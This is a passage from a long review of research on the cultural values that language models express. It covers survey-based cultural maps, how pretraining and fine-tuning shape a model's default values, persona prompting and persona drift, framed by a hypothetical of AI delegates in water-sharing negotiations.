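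The questions that models refuse are among those that best distinguish one culture from another. Researchers can reword them, but this can change the result. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" to avoid a refusal, the median ratio for that question was 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the survey's own wording, "How important is God".

### Closed and open questions

No delegate in the river talks will have to answer a survey question such as how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues point out in *Survey Response Generation* that developers typically train models to write open text, and that researchers have yet to agree on a standard way of getting closed answers from them.

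Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, tested whether models' answers match real cultures better when the questions are open. They put the ten questions to five models in four formats: the usual scale; the scale reversed; a proposition such as "Abortion is always justifiable", on which the model was told to take a clear stance; and the same proposition, to which the model was free to answer as it liked. The models played a married, well-educated man of 52 in Berlin, Dhaka or New York. GPT-4o converted the open answers into survey scores. Near misses earned partial credit. On a ten-point scale, for example, an 8 where the survey had a 6 counted as 1 − 2/9, or 78 per cent.

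Reversing the scale alone cut GPT-4's match with the United States from 74 to 49 per cent. Llama 3.3's match with the United States rose from 47 per cent on the usual scale to 76 per cent when it answered freely. But DeepSeek-R1's match with Germany fell from 89 to 75 per cent, and GPT-4o's match with Bangladesh fell from 85 to 62. In English, an open format did best in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country. Two of the four formats were open, so one of them would do best about half the time by chance, which makes this weak evidence that open questions are better in general. The evidence is stronger for the United States, where an open format did best with all five models.

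The better argument for open questions is that they reveal things a scale cannot record. When the models played Germans or Americans, they sometimes replied that faith was a private matter or that abortion was up to the woman concerned. Between 5 and 7 per cent of the free answers for these two countries fitted none of the survey's options. There were no such answers for Bangladesh or for the Philippines, which Kabir and colleagues added as a check. They think the evasions accurately reflect societies that leave such choices to the individual. Another possibility is that the models fell back on their usual caution, which a Bangladeshi persona suppressed. Both readings involve a belief in individual choice that would not have been visible in a score from 1 to 10. Similarly, the river draft gave each adult a tradable water right, an assumption that appears only when a model writes freely.

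Free text has to be interpreted, however, and GPT-4o did most of the interpreting here. Kabir and colleagues checked 200 of its readings by hand and found 95.7 per cent of them accurate. On the map's questions, most of the disagreements were about God, homosexuality and abortion. The human readers found it hard to turn hedged answers on these topics into numbers, while GPT-4o did so readily. If GPT-4o used its own default values to settle such cases, those values would affect the measurement too.

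### What the map can still support

Despite the noise they found, Nguyen and Ahmad confirmed the leaning that Tao and colleagues had reported. With neutral prompts, all ten models they could place fell on the self-expression side of the map, including the four from China. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) asked five other models to answer as members of 234 occupations, without naming a country. For most occupational fields, the answers stayed on the self-expression side, many of them near Protestant Europe, although finance and security jobs moved the models towards the secular end. All three studies used the same ten questions in English, so they cannot show that the leaning extends to other languages or subjects.

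Researchers can reduce the noise by changing how they question the models. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to estimate what share of a country's people would choose each option, and averaged ten estimates per question. The models generally placed the 40 countries close to their latest surveyed positions, but the estimates were several years out of date. This result is encouraging, but the method tests what the models know about a country, and they could still write their default values into a draft agreement.

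Whether a distance on the map is meaningful depends mostly on its size. GPT-4o's distance of 4.10 from Jordan is well above 2.41, the largest shift that a change of tone produced in any of the models Nguyen and Ahmad tested. Its distances from Finland and Andorra differ by only 0.01, which is too little to call the model more Finnish than Andorran. When Nguyen and Ahmad placed GPT-4o themselves, their result was about 0.45 from the reference point they had taken from Tao and colleagues. That gap is more than twice the model's original distance from Finland. GPT-4o-mini, from the same family, was about 3 units from GPT-4o.

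The upstream villagers could reasonably expect a model with no persona to lean towards self-expression values when it works in English, and they could check its drafts for this. But if a company told them that its model was 0.3 units closer to their country than a rival's, they should ask whether the difference remains when the tone of the prompt changes.

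## How training gives a model its default values

The upstream villagers can expect a model working in English to lean towards self-expression values, but Tao and colleagues could not tell whether the training text, the language of the prompts or the developers caused this. Switching to another developer may remove the lean if it comes from later training, but probably won't if it comes from internet text, since every model trained on that text is likely to share it.

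### What the pretraining text over-represents

If 90 of every 100 passages about sharing a river in a model's pretraining text mention rights and prices, the model will usually mention them when it continues a sentence on the subject, even if many people share rivers in other ways. The model's defaults depend on how much people have written online, which differs enormously between languages. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) lists the shares of 24 languages in a 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public web archive often used for training. English makes up 44.8 per cent. Hindi has about 609 million speakers and makes up 0.19 per cent. Japanese has 126 million speakers and makes up 5.2 per cent, which is roughly 130 times as much text per speaker as Hindi.

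An early example of how such text affects a model comes from 2021, when OpenAI's GPT-3 had received little training beyond this first stage. More than 93 per cent of its training text was in English. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-3 summarised laws, speeches and works of philosophy from different cultures. The model recast Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty. It turned Simone de Beauvoir's feminist criticism into dating advice that assumed men and women have fixed natures, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a text about controlling immigration. The model was given the original text each time and still replaced the values in it. A mediator might do the same when summarising what the upstream elders had said.

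GPT-3 better preserved the values in documents from the United Nations and UNESCO when summarising them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that wording that many countries have agreed on resists distortion, though these documents may also have been closer to what the model would have written by default. The study was exploratory, and a model that summarises poorly will distort some texts whatever its values. Nobody can rerun the tests, because the original GPT-3 no longer exists.

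A shortage of text does not seem to be the whole problem. If it were, models that are better at Danish or Portuguese should also give answers closer to those of Danish or Portuguese speakers. Google's Gemma models showed this pattern, but *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm et al.) found no consistent link between language ability and cultural fit across the three model families it compared.

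### What example answers teach

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also looked for the stage of training at which a model starts to favour particular countries. They wrote 1,320 questions about culture that don't specify a place, such as which sacred texts people study, and asked eight chat models each question in 24 languages. Another model then listed the countries in each answer. About two-thirds of the time, the models chose a country where the language of the question is official. Excluding those countries, Japan averaged 577 mentions per language (out of 10,560 answers), the United States 414 and India 197. Even in English, the models mentioned Japan more often than the United States.

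Japan's lead is less general than the paper's title suggests. Among the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, the United States was ahead of Japan in 11, including Korean, Hindi and Swahili. The amount of Japanese text does not explain the lead. German and Russian have larger shares of Common Crawl than Japanese, yet Germany averaged only 92 mentions and Russia 33.

To separate the stages, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues put the English questions to eight other models in two versions, the base model (after pretraining only) and the finished chat model. Four of them show the pattern:

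| Model | Developer's country | Mentions of Japan, base → finished | Mentions of the US, base → finished | Mentions of China, base → finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | United States | 164 → 407 | 144 → 391 | 85 → 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | United States | 124 → 269 | 317 → 217 | 80 → 18 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 98 → 233 | 146 → 580 | 73 → 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 98 → 321 | 385 → 304 | 32 → 310 |

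Mentions of Japan rose in all eight models. Mentions of the United States rose in four models and fell in the other four, including all three versions of the Chinese model Qwen. Mentions of China rose in the three Qwen versions and fell in the other five models.

The finished models named more countries than the base models did but concentrated their mentions on fewer of them. Normalised entropy measures how evenly the mentions are spread, and is 1 if every country named gets the same number. Three countries with 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the mentions would score 0.58. The average fell from 0.73 for the base models to 0.65 for the finished ones.

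In the OLMo family, whose developer also publishes the versions between the base and finished models, most of the change came during instruction tuning, when the model is trained on example answers. OLMo-2-7B mentioned the United States 97 times as a base model, 520 times after instruction tuning and 566 times when finished. In OLMo-2-32B, mentions of Japan rose from 61 to 361 after instruction tuning, then fell to 221 in the finished model, so later training can undo part of the effect.

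Base models only continue text, so they needed a different prompt, with four worked examples. They failed to answer an average of 243 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 13 for the finished models, so some of the rise in mentions comes from answering more often. The change of prompt is probably not the main cause, because finished OLMo models given the base models' prompt still favoured Japan and the United States. A more serious limitation is that a model can mention a country without sharing its values. A delegate that illustrates every point with a Japanese example might still argue for individual water rights.

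In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied models' opinions directly. They trained small Llama and Qwen models, stopping at intervals to ask them 550 questions on 11 topics (for example, whether a country should stop immigration). GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

WildChat is a set of example answers taken from real conversations with the older model GPT-3.5. Training a Llama model on it made the model's answers about immigration 38 percentage points more neutral, and the change was nearly complete after 9 per cent of the training. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written exercises, its answers became 15 points more supportive of immigration. The models had picked up the stance most common in each set. In samples on the topics tested, 72 per cent of WildChat's answers were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's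 were supportive. Both sets are meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions. In the same way, thousands of sample contracts with individual owners might teach a delegate that water belongs to individuals.

A majority among the examples can also become a larger majority in the model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly give different answers. They trained models on mixtures from 0 to 100 per cent of one group's answers, then calculated how often each model sided with that group:

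agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

Suppose 70 per cent of the training examples are Democratic, and the trained model gives the Democratic answer to 90 questions and the Republican answer to 10. Its agreement score is 0.9, so training has amplified the imbalance by 0.2. All the models amplified the imbalance on questions covered in training. Their answers to other questions shifted the same way, but less. Amplification mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, as many current models do. They still favoured the larger group, but roughly in proportion to its share of the examples. If a village's view appears in 30 per cent of the examples, amplification could mean that it appears in much less than 30 per cent of the answers.

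Liu and colleagues found that these preferences also pass from one model to another. They trained smaller models, some from other developers, on a larger model's answers to ordinary tasks that included no explicit questions of opinion. The smaller models still acquired the larger model's preferences. Developers often train on other models' output, which might help explain why models from different countries share habits such as mentioning Japan. However, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not examine the example answers.

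### What raters and written principles reward

Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training on two popular collections of paired answers had little effect on the models' opinions overall, although raters' values might be expected to enter at this stage. The two answers in a pair usually took the same position and differed in tone or length, so choosing between them taught the model about style. The effect was larger on climate change, where two of the three training methods made answers 20 and 27 points more supportive.

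The researchers then wrote pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation moved the model strongly towards the preferred position if it already leaned that way, and only partway if it did not. Proximal policy optimisation, which penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, changed almost nothing. Raters' choices therefore matter most when the answers they compare express different values. A rater who compares two polite drafts that both assume individual water rights cannot reject that assumption by choosing between them.

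Some developers also write down what they want to reward. Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution, a list of principles that the model uses to assess and revise its answers. Under one principle, the model should choose the response that is "least discriminatory", and others draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 questions from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and compared its answers with national averages from 90 countries. Pourdavood chose questions on which countries disagree strongly, so the results provide little evidence about less divisive subjects.

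Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th (0.77) and Libya last (0.28). On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's answers fell outside the range of the 90 national averages. Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions "that no human population holds".

That conclusion is too strong, because he compared a single respondent with national averages. Claude rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability every time, and the highest national average was 9.02. But if 90 per cent of a country's people answered 10 and the rest answered 1, the average would be 9.1, so Claude's 10 would be above the average even though most people gave the same answer. The data do show that Claude tends to choose the most liberal option, which is a position many people hold.

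Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay. In three-quarters of cases, adding a line such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt" did not change the values implied by the advice. Claude took a clear side 80 per cent of the time on gender and family, compared with 13 per cent on moral questions such as abortion. Another copy of Claude scored the answers, but a human who checked 40 of them almost always agreed with the scores. A delegate built on this model might well press for women upstream to have their own turn at the water, which some of them would welcome but the village would not have asked for.

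The study cannot show that the constitution caused any of this, because Pourdavood did not compare two versions of Claude that differed only in their constitutions. When he removed the instruction to answer as if completing a survey, refusals rose from 15 to 44 per cent, but on the 33 questions Claude answered both ways, its answers were almost identical. The values were therefore already in the model, but Pourdavood acknowledges that they could have come from pretraining, human raters or the constitution. A smaller Claude model gave similar answers, but this doesn't help to separate the causes because the same company trained it in a similar way.

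GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's, so a model can have a liberal, northern European profile without Claude's constitution. But the wording of a constitution can evidently affect bias. Pourdavood cites an experiment in which a model trained on principles chosen by about 1,000 Americans showed less bias on several measures than one trained on principles written by researchers. However, nobody in that experiment represented a community like the one upstream.

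### One Western default, or several?

Models from different countries can have different defaults. In a four-page workshop paper, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report that Western models consistently put autonomy first while Chinese models favour harmony. They attribute this to "cultural imprinting" in two stages, pretraining and then human feedback. This is plausible, but Western and Chinese models may differ in their training text, example answers and raters all at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each stage contributed.

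Political differences between developers are easier to see. In October 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reported a test by the evaluation company Vals AI in which 25 models answered hundreds of sensitive questions about China. The six with the strongest pro-China lean were all Chinese. However, another Chinese model, MiMo V2.6 Pro, leaned less toward China than three American models did, and GLM-5.3 Flash plainly said that China violates human rights. Chinese companies have to follow content rules on political topics, which may explain part of the lean. Further training can reduce it, but Ozerov notes that it still appears at times in some retrained Qwen models.

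The test measures agreement with a government, which is a poor guide to a culture. An answer counts as pro-China if it repeats official positions, favours government authority or describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", so the standard of neutrality is Western. The scores also depend on the set-up. Most models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, and forcing yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially. Chinese models' pro-China lean typically shrank when they worked as coding agents, so a chat score may not predict how a delegate will behave.

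The case for a single Western default rests mainly on the cultural map, where even the Chinese models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell on the self-expression side. This is compatible with what Kan and colleagues report, because a Chinese model's answers could favor harmony more than an American model's and still favor self-expression more than most people's answers worldwide. The evidence so far suggests that models broadly share a liberal lean on subjects the map covers, such as homosexuality and abortion, and differ more by developer on politics.

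They also differ on how far custom should bind individuals, and the developer's nationality is a poor guide to where a model stands. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and finished models on whether they follow a culture's norms or allow for personal preference. Later training moved the American model Llama furthest towards personal preference, and the Chinese model Qwen slightly in the same direction. It moved DeepSeek, also Chinese, towards following cultural norms, and the French model Mistral further still. A village that wanted its delegate to respect the elders' turns could not safely choose a model by its developer's country, and would have to ask each one about water and about what should happen when a household wants to break with custom.

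## Telling a model to speak as a member of a culture

A village that cannot find a model with suitable default values can still instruct an available model to speak as a member of the village's culture. This takes one sentence and no technical skill, so much of the research on models and culture relies on it.

### From the instruction to the answer

*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, uses a one-line persona much like that of Tao and colleagues, and a longer one built in two steps. The model first expands a short description into a character with a name, age, appearance, experience and personality, and then answers as that character. The model invents most of the added detail, so its assumptions about, say, farmers in northern Thailand become part of the persona before anyone asks a question.

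A persona changes a model's output because the model continues the text it is given, which includes the persona. After "you are an Indian person", the most likely next words are ones that followed similar phrases in the training data, whether or not Indian people wrote them. The model's default values remain and can fill in anything the persona doesn't specify.

Without a persona, a model may switch between answering as a human and as a machine. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, asked GPT-4 how important leisure time was in its life. It sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes chose "not at all important", explaining that an AI doesn't need leisure. Across the ten models they tested, naming a nationality raised the share of usable answers from 90 to 95 per cent.

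A persona also changes the model's voice, sometimes absurdly. When asked to describe its ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described running bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Llama began several of its answers as a Russian with "Comrade". In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3 to imagine that it was "proudly and thoroughly" from Italy, then asked whether squabbling children should compete or negotiate for their toys. It addressed the parent as "Amico mio" and recommended negotiation in the name of family harmony. It also recommended talking when they asked the question in Italian with no persona. In this example, which proves little on its own, the persona changed the wording but not the advice.

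### Naming a nationality or switching language

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested whether a model's answers come closer to those of a country's people when the prompt names their nationality or when it is written in their language. They asked ten models from American, French and Chinese developers, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire. They paired each of 11 languages with one country, such as Hindi with India, and had native speakers correct the translations.

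They compared three prompts. The first used the local language and asked for the perspective of "a human". The second used the local language and named a nationality ("an Indian person"). The third named the nationality in English. For each question, they calculated how closely the models' answers followed people's from country to country, as a correlation:

| Prompt | World Values Survey questions | Hofstede's dimensions |
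|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, nationality named | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, nationality named | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Naming the nationality in the prompt improved the match much more than switching language did. When the nationality was named, switching from English to the people's own language made the match worse. The researchers suggest that models store their knowledge of how cultures compare mainly in English, which would mean that this knowledge comes largely from people who write in English.

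A second comparison was more favorable to local languages. For each country, the researchers took 23 of the survey questions together and checked whether the models gave high and low ratings to the same things as its people did. The average correlation was 0.47 for the first prompt, 0.57 for the second and 0.55 for the third. Once the prompt named the nationality, also using the local language made almost no difference on average.

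The correlation varied widely between the countries in these averages. With the English persona, it was 0.92 for the Netherlands, 0.87 for the United States and 0.85 for Germany, but 0.32 for Turkey and 0.20 for India. When the models answered as Indians, their answers were much closer to those of Americans (0.72) than to those of Indians. The Arab persona did move the models away from the countries they usually match best, but its answers matched those of Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) better than those of Egyptians (0.48). The Egyptian figure is less certain, because interviewers in Egypt left out four of the questions, all on sex or sexuality.

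Even when the correlation is high, a model's answers can be seriously wrong, because correlation measures the pattern of answers and not their level. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), people in Iran, Turkey and the Netherlands gave homosexuality average ratings of 1.6, 2.1 and 9.0. The models' averages over the three kinds of prompt were 7.8, 7.9 and 10.0. The correlation across these three countries is almost exactly 1, yet the models' average for Iran is more than 6 points too high.

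On other questions the persona exaggerates. The survey asks how important religion is, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), and the averages for Germany and India show what each part of the prompt contributes:

| Who answered | Germany | India | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.73 | 1.56 | 1.17 |
| Models in German or Hindi, as "a human" | 2.71 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Models in German or Hindi, nationality named | 3.07 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
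| Models in English, nationality named | 3.28 | 1.27 | 2.01 |

Prompting in the local language alone produced no difference between Germany and India. Naming the nationality in English made simulated Germans less religious and simulated Indians more religious than real ones, so the gap between them was nearly twice its real size. Combining the local language with the nationality came closest here, although it had no such advantage overall. Naming the nationality in English didn't exaggerate religiosity or its absence in every country, since simulated Iranians cared somewhat less about religion (1.70) than real ones (1.41, where a lower score means religion matters more).

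The models followed differences between countries best on questions such as religion, casual sex and sex before marriage, and worst on the importance of politics and of knowing about science. This suggests that a persona brings out the contrasts people write about most. It can miss values that people write about less, such as obedience. In Egypt, 56 per cent of people put obedience among the most important qualities for a child to learn, compared with 11 per cent of the models' answers for that country. For religious faith, the figures were 82 and 31 per cent. The models' figures again include prompts that named no nationality, so a persona alone might do better. But an upstream delegate could easily talk about God in every message and leave out the deference that the elders expect.

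Rigouts Terryn and Bulté ran their tests in late 2024 and early 2025. The newer models that Daryani and colleagues tested could estimate most countries' opinions well, but estimating Indians' opinions is a different skill from answering as an Indian would.

### Advice for people from 36 countries

A delegate also has to decide what its community should do, and a survey question tests this only indirectly. Kharchenko and colleagues wrote 50 requests for advice for each of five Hofstede dimensions, with some help from GPT-3.5. In one, a medicine protects the user's vulnerable family from infection but makes the user miserable. Taking it counts as the collectivist choice and refusing it as the individualist one. The prompt told the model not to offer both sides.

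They put the requests to five models for 36 countries, either with a persona or in a language tied to the country. They then checked whether the advice matched each country's cultural scores, for example whether individualist advice was more common for countries that score high on individualism. With personas, the correlations for individualism were positive but modest in all five models (0.18 to 0.46). Those for long-term orientation were close to zero (−0.11 to 0.08), and those for power distance were negative in four of the five models, down to −0.49 for GPT-4. GPT-4's advice tended to favour hierarchy less for countries whose people accept it more, so it may poorly represent a village that wants its elders to allot the water.

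The researchers nevertheless conclude that the models can distinguish between countries' values but do not consistently reflect those differences when giving advice. They measured how accurately each model's responses sorted countries into high and low on each dimension. For GPT-4o with personas, the accuracy was 0.86 on power distance, although the correlation between its advice and countries' scores was −0.11.

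The evidence that models fail to uphold the values is stronger than the evidence that they can tell them apart. The accuracies are each model's highest, and with only two categories, guessing would be right about half the time, or more often if most countries belong to one category. The paper's text reports only one significant correlation, 0.71 for GPT-4o on individualism in widely used languages, but its main table marks 40 of 50 correlations as significant. With thousands of answers, even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant, so the sizes of the correlations are a better guide, and most are small.

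Japan and the United States have similar scores in the recent, revised individualism figures that Kharchenko and colleagues used, but the models mostly gave collectivist advice for Japan and individualist advice for the United States. Kharchenko and colleagues suspect that inaccurate training data caused this error. However, the Hofstede scores that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté list are 46 for Japan and 91 for the United States, which fits the models' advice. The models may have learned an out-of-date description of Japan, or the revised scores may be wrong.

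### Outsiders' portraits and flattened groups

If a persona draws on whatever followed similar phrases in the training data, it matters who wrote those phrases. Authors seldom state their identity. A villager describing the August water turns has no reason to add that she is a villager, while a visiting journalist will identify her as one in the first line. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that a model told to speak as a member of a group will therefore often sound like an outsider imitating a member.

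The researchers tested this with 3,200 people and 16 identities in the United States, such as Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. Members of each group answered open questions for themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023 also answered, with instructions to speak from the perspective of each identity. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to test whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

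Each identity had 24 comparisons, using six measures for each of four models, on the question of what it is like to belong to the group in American society. The model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. White Americans rarely mention being white, so most explicit mentions of it may come from others. The effect appeared for only some groups on political questions, and it did not appear on tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 answered that it could not fully see the crowds at the border, as if the person's politics came from their impaired vision.

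Prompting with a name sometimes worked better than prompting with a group label. When the prompt said "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man", the models' answers were often closer to what Black men had written themselves, presumably because people's names appear beside text they wrote. The improvement was smaller for white names, and it would be hard to reproduce for a village whose members publish little.

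The same experiment measured flattening. In almost every comparison, 100 answers from a model were less varied than 100 answers from members of the group. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically took only three of the five possible positions on a question. When asked about being non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned people who ignore one's pronouns. Human participants disagreed over who counts as non-binary, and one used both "he" and "they".

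Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the way models learn to predict text. For each word in the training data, the model receives a penalty, called cross-entropy loss, which is larger when the model gave that word a lower probability. They argue that this rewards likely answers and discourages variety.

That is only a partial explanation. Suppose villagers write in 70 of 100 passages that elders should allot the water, and in the other 30 that a board should. The penalty for each passage is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the view in it. A model that gives the elders 70 per cent has an average penalty of 0.61. One that gives them 99 per cent averages 1.39, because it incurs a large penalty on each of the 30 passages that favour a board. So this training by itself favours the true split, provided that the model can tell which passages villagers wrote.

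The variety can disappear after the model has learned it. If the software always picks the most probable word, a word with a 70 per cent probability appears every time. Later training can also reward one safe kind of answer, and Wang and colleagues suspect this happened with the two GPT models. It cannot be the only cause, because Wizard Vicuna, which was trained on examples without moralising answers, gave answers with little variety too. Missing information about authorship may also contribute, since a model that cannot tell which passages villagers wrote cannot learn how villagers' views differ.

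A model's temperature controls how often it picks less probable words. Raising GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 made its wording as varied as people's, but only because the text was turning into nonsense. The opinions it expressed were still less diverse than people's.

Varied answers are also weak evidence that a persona represents anyone. On tasks whose only aim was to collect many different ideas, Wang and colleagues compared personas based on race, gender or age with personas based on star signs, personality types or random hobbies. Every model could reach its widest range of answers without the demographic identities. If an AI delegate simulates ten villagers who give different answers, those differences may not reflect differences among real villagers.

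All of these identities are American, but the same two problems appear with nationalities. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that a model answering as a "typical person" falls among Catholic European countries on the cultural map. Telling it to answer as someone from a particular country moves its answers towards that country's, but not far enough, and they still vary much less than those of real respondents. The prompt may be partly responsible for the lack of variety, because a request for an "average human being" from India describes a single person rather than a billion people with differing views.

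### Whether an assigned culture takes hold and lasts

A delegate needs separate abilities to express its community's values and to keep to them while someone argues back. Instantiation is whether the model expresses the assigned values when it starts to speak, and drift is a later change in values it expressed at first. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) measured both.

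The researchers built 1,238 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey in eight cultural regions. Each persona had the respondent's age, job, religion and other details, plus a high, medium or low position on each axis of the cultural map, based on the respondent's answers. They also assigned each persona a style of argument at random. Personas from different cultures then discussed 15 topics in pairs, including limits on farmers' water use in a drought-prone region. Each persona took part in about six conversations, and a summary of each conversation went into its prompt for the next.

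Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged what each persona had said and rated the persona on a five-point scale for each axis, once for the first two conversations and once for the whole history. Under the strict rule, a persona with traditional values passed only if the judge rated it as leaning traditional or strongly traditional. The lenient rule also accepted "balanced". A persona counted as having drifted if the two ratings differed.

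| Model | Showed the assigned values at the outset (strict / lenient) | Drifted (strict / lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% / 52.5% | 1.9% / 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% / 47.5% | 3.9% / 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% / 37.1% | 6.4% / 2.4% |

The paper gives the initial failure rate as "nearly 50%" in one place and "more than 50%" in another, and five of the six figures in the table support the higher one. The low drift does not show that the personas were accurate, because a persona that began with the wrong values and kept them counts as stable.

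The largest movement was towards traditional and survival values, so the personas were not simply falling back on the liberal defaults that models show in surveys. About 10 per cent of the personas started with both traditional and survival values. By the end, the judge placed 18 per cent of GPT-4o's personas in that group, and 37 and 39 per cent of the other two models'. The share in the middle on both axes fell from 20 per cent to between 7 and 13 per cent. The topics may have contributed, because a conversation about crop prices or unemployment benefit is bound to mention economic security, whatever the speaker's values. For the river talks, the loss of moderates is the greater concern, because they are often the people who could accept either side's plan.

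Instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive made its odds of failing to show the assigned values about 5 times as high, and for the other two models the odds were a little over 3 times as high. If GPT-4o failed half the time without the instruction, it would fail about 83 per cent of the time with it. Atif and colleagues conjecture that the instruction sets off a general habit of arguing in whatever way sounds effective and acceptable, which competes with the persona. This could directly affect negotiations, since most people would want their delegate to be persuasive.

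Giving the model more details about a person did not help either. When the researchers removed the demographic details and kept only the values, strict success at the outset rose to 71 per cent for GPT-4o and 68 per cent for Gemini, though only to 39 per cent for Gemma. A model told that someone is elderly, rural and devout may rely on generalisations about such people rather than on the values it was given. But some of the improvement probably comes from the choice of personas. The second test used just 82, spread evenly over the possible combinations of values, so it contained fewer of the moderates on whom models do worst.

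The judge is the weakest part of the study. On 40 conversations, its agreement with two human readers was 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It agreed much better with one reader (0.67) than with the other (0.35). The researchers treat their percentages as approximate. The judge's errors would also affect the two measures differently. If it consistently mistook a traditional persona for a moderate one, the study would count the persona as failing at the outset but not as drifting.

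Two features of the design could also have kept measured drift low. The judge gave both verdicts in one reply after reading the whole history, including the first two conversations. The prompt also reminded every persona that values are "deeply ingrained" and take repeated engagement to change. These flaws are unlikely to explain all of the wide gap between the two measures, but the true rate of drift could well be higher.

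For a village, the two failures call for different precautions. If delegates mostly drifted, the elders could approve an opening statement and then check every few days for changes. If a delegate has the wrong values from its first message, those checks will find no changes, and people may take its consistency as a sign that it is reliable. The village would do better to hold practice arguments about water before the talks, give the delegate the same instruction to persuade that it will have in the talks, and let villagers who disagree with one another read the transcripts. They would still need to follow the real talks, because the personas in this study never had to reach an agreement, and a delegate under pressure to close a deal has more reason to shift.

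## Correcting a model with survey data, further training and debate

If practice arguments show that the village's delegate has the wrong values, the village can try to correct it before the talks. Researchers have tried building better personas, training the model further, and having several models debate before giving one answer. The personas and the training usually rely on the World Values Survey both to make the correction and to score it. A model could therefore score well by learning how people in a country fill in a questionnaire, without learning much else about them.

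### Personas built from people's own answers

If a prompt says only that a model is Ghanaian, the model has to infer what Ghanaians value. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* describes a way to base personas on real people's answers instead. The researchers had a language model write a sentence beginning with "You" for every possible answer to the questions behind the cultural map. Each persona consists of the sentences that match one respondent's answers. A sentence must not imply more than the answer it represents. For example, the researchers told the model writing the sentences that opposing homosexuality should not imply conservative views in general. Personas written without such warnings were less accurate.

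The model answered each new question once per persona. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to every option, then averaged the probabilities over all the personas from a country. They tested 12 models on 35 other questions from the survey in ten countries. The table shows how far the models' estimates were from a country's real average, as a percentage of the scale's length.

| What the prompt described | UK | Iceland | Ghana | Jordan | All ten countries |
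|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical human | 12.4 | 12.5 | 21.0 | 21.3 | 16.4 |
| Someone from the country | 11.7 | 15.7 | 17.4 | 17.0 | 15.4 |
| A person's age, education and so on | 10.0 | 11.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 13.8 |
| A person's values | 8.6 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 12.5 | 10.8 |

On a ten-point scale, replacing the country's name with value personas cut the average error from about 1.4 points to 1.0. Naming Iceland made the estimates worse than naming no country. For Ghana, details such as age and education were no better than the country's name, but descriptions of values reduced the error by almost a third.

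The answers were still less varied than people's. The usual remedy is a higher temperature, but on a rating scale this also pulls the average towards the middle. The researchers therefore added a correction:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(βr)

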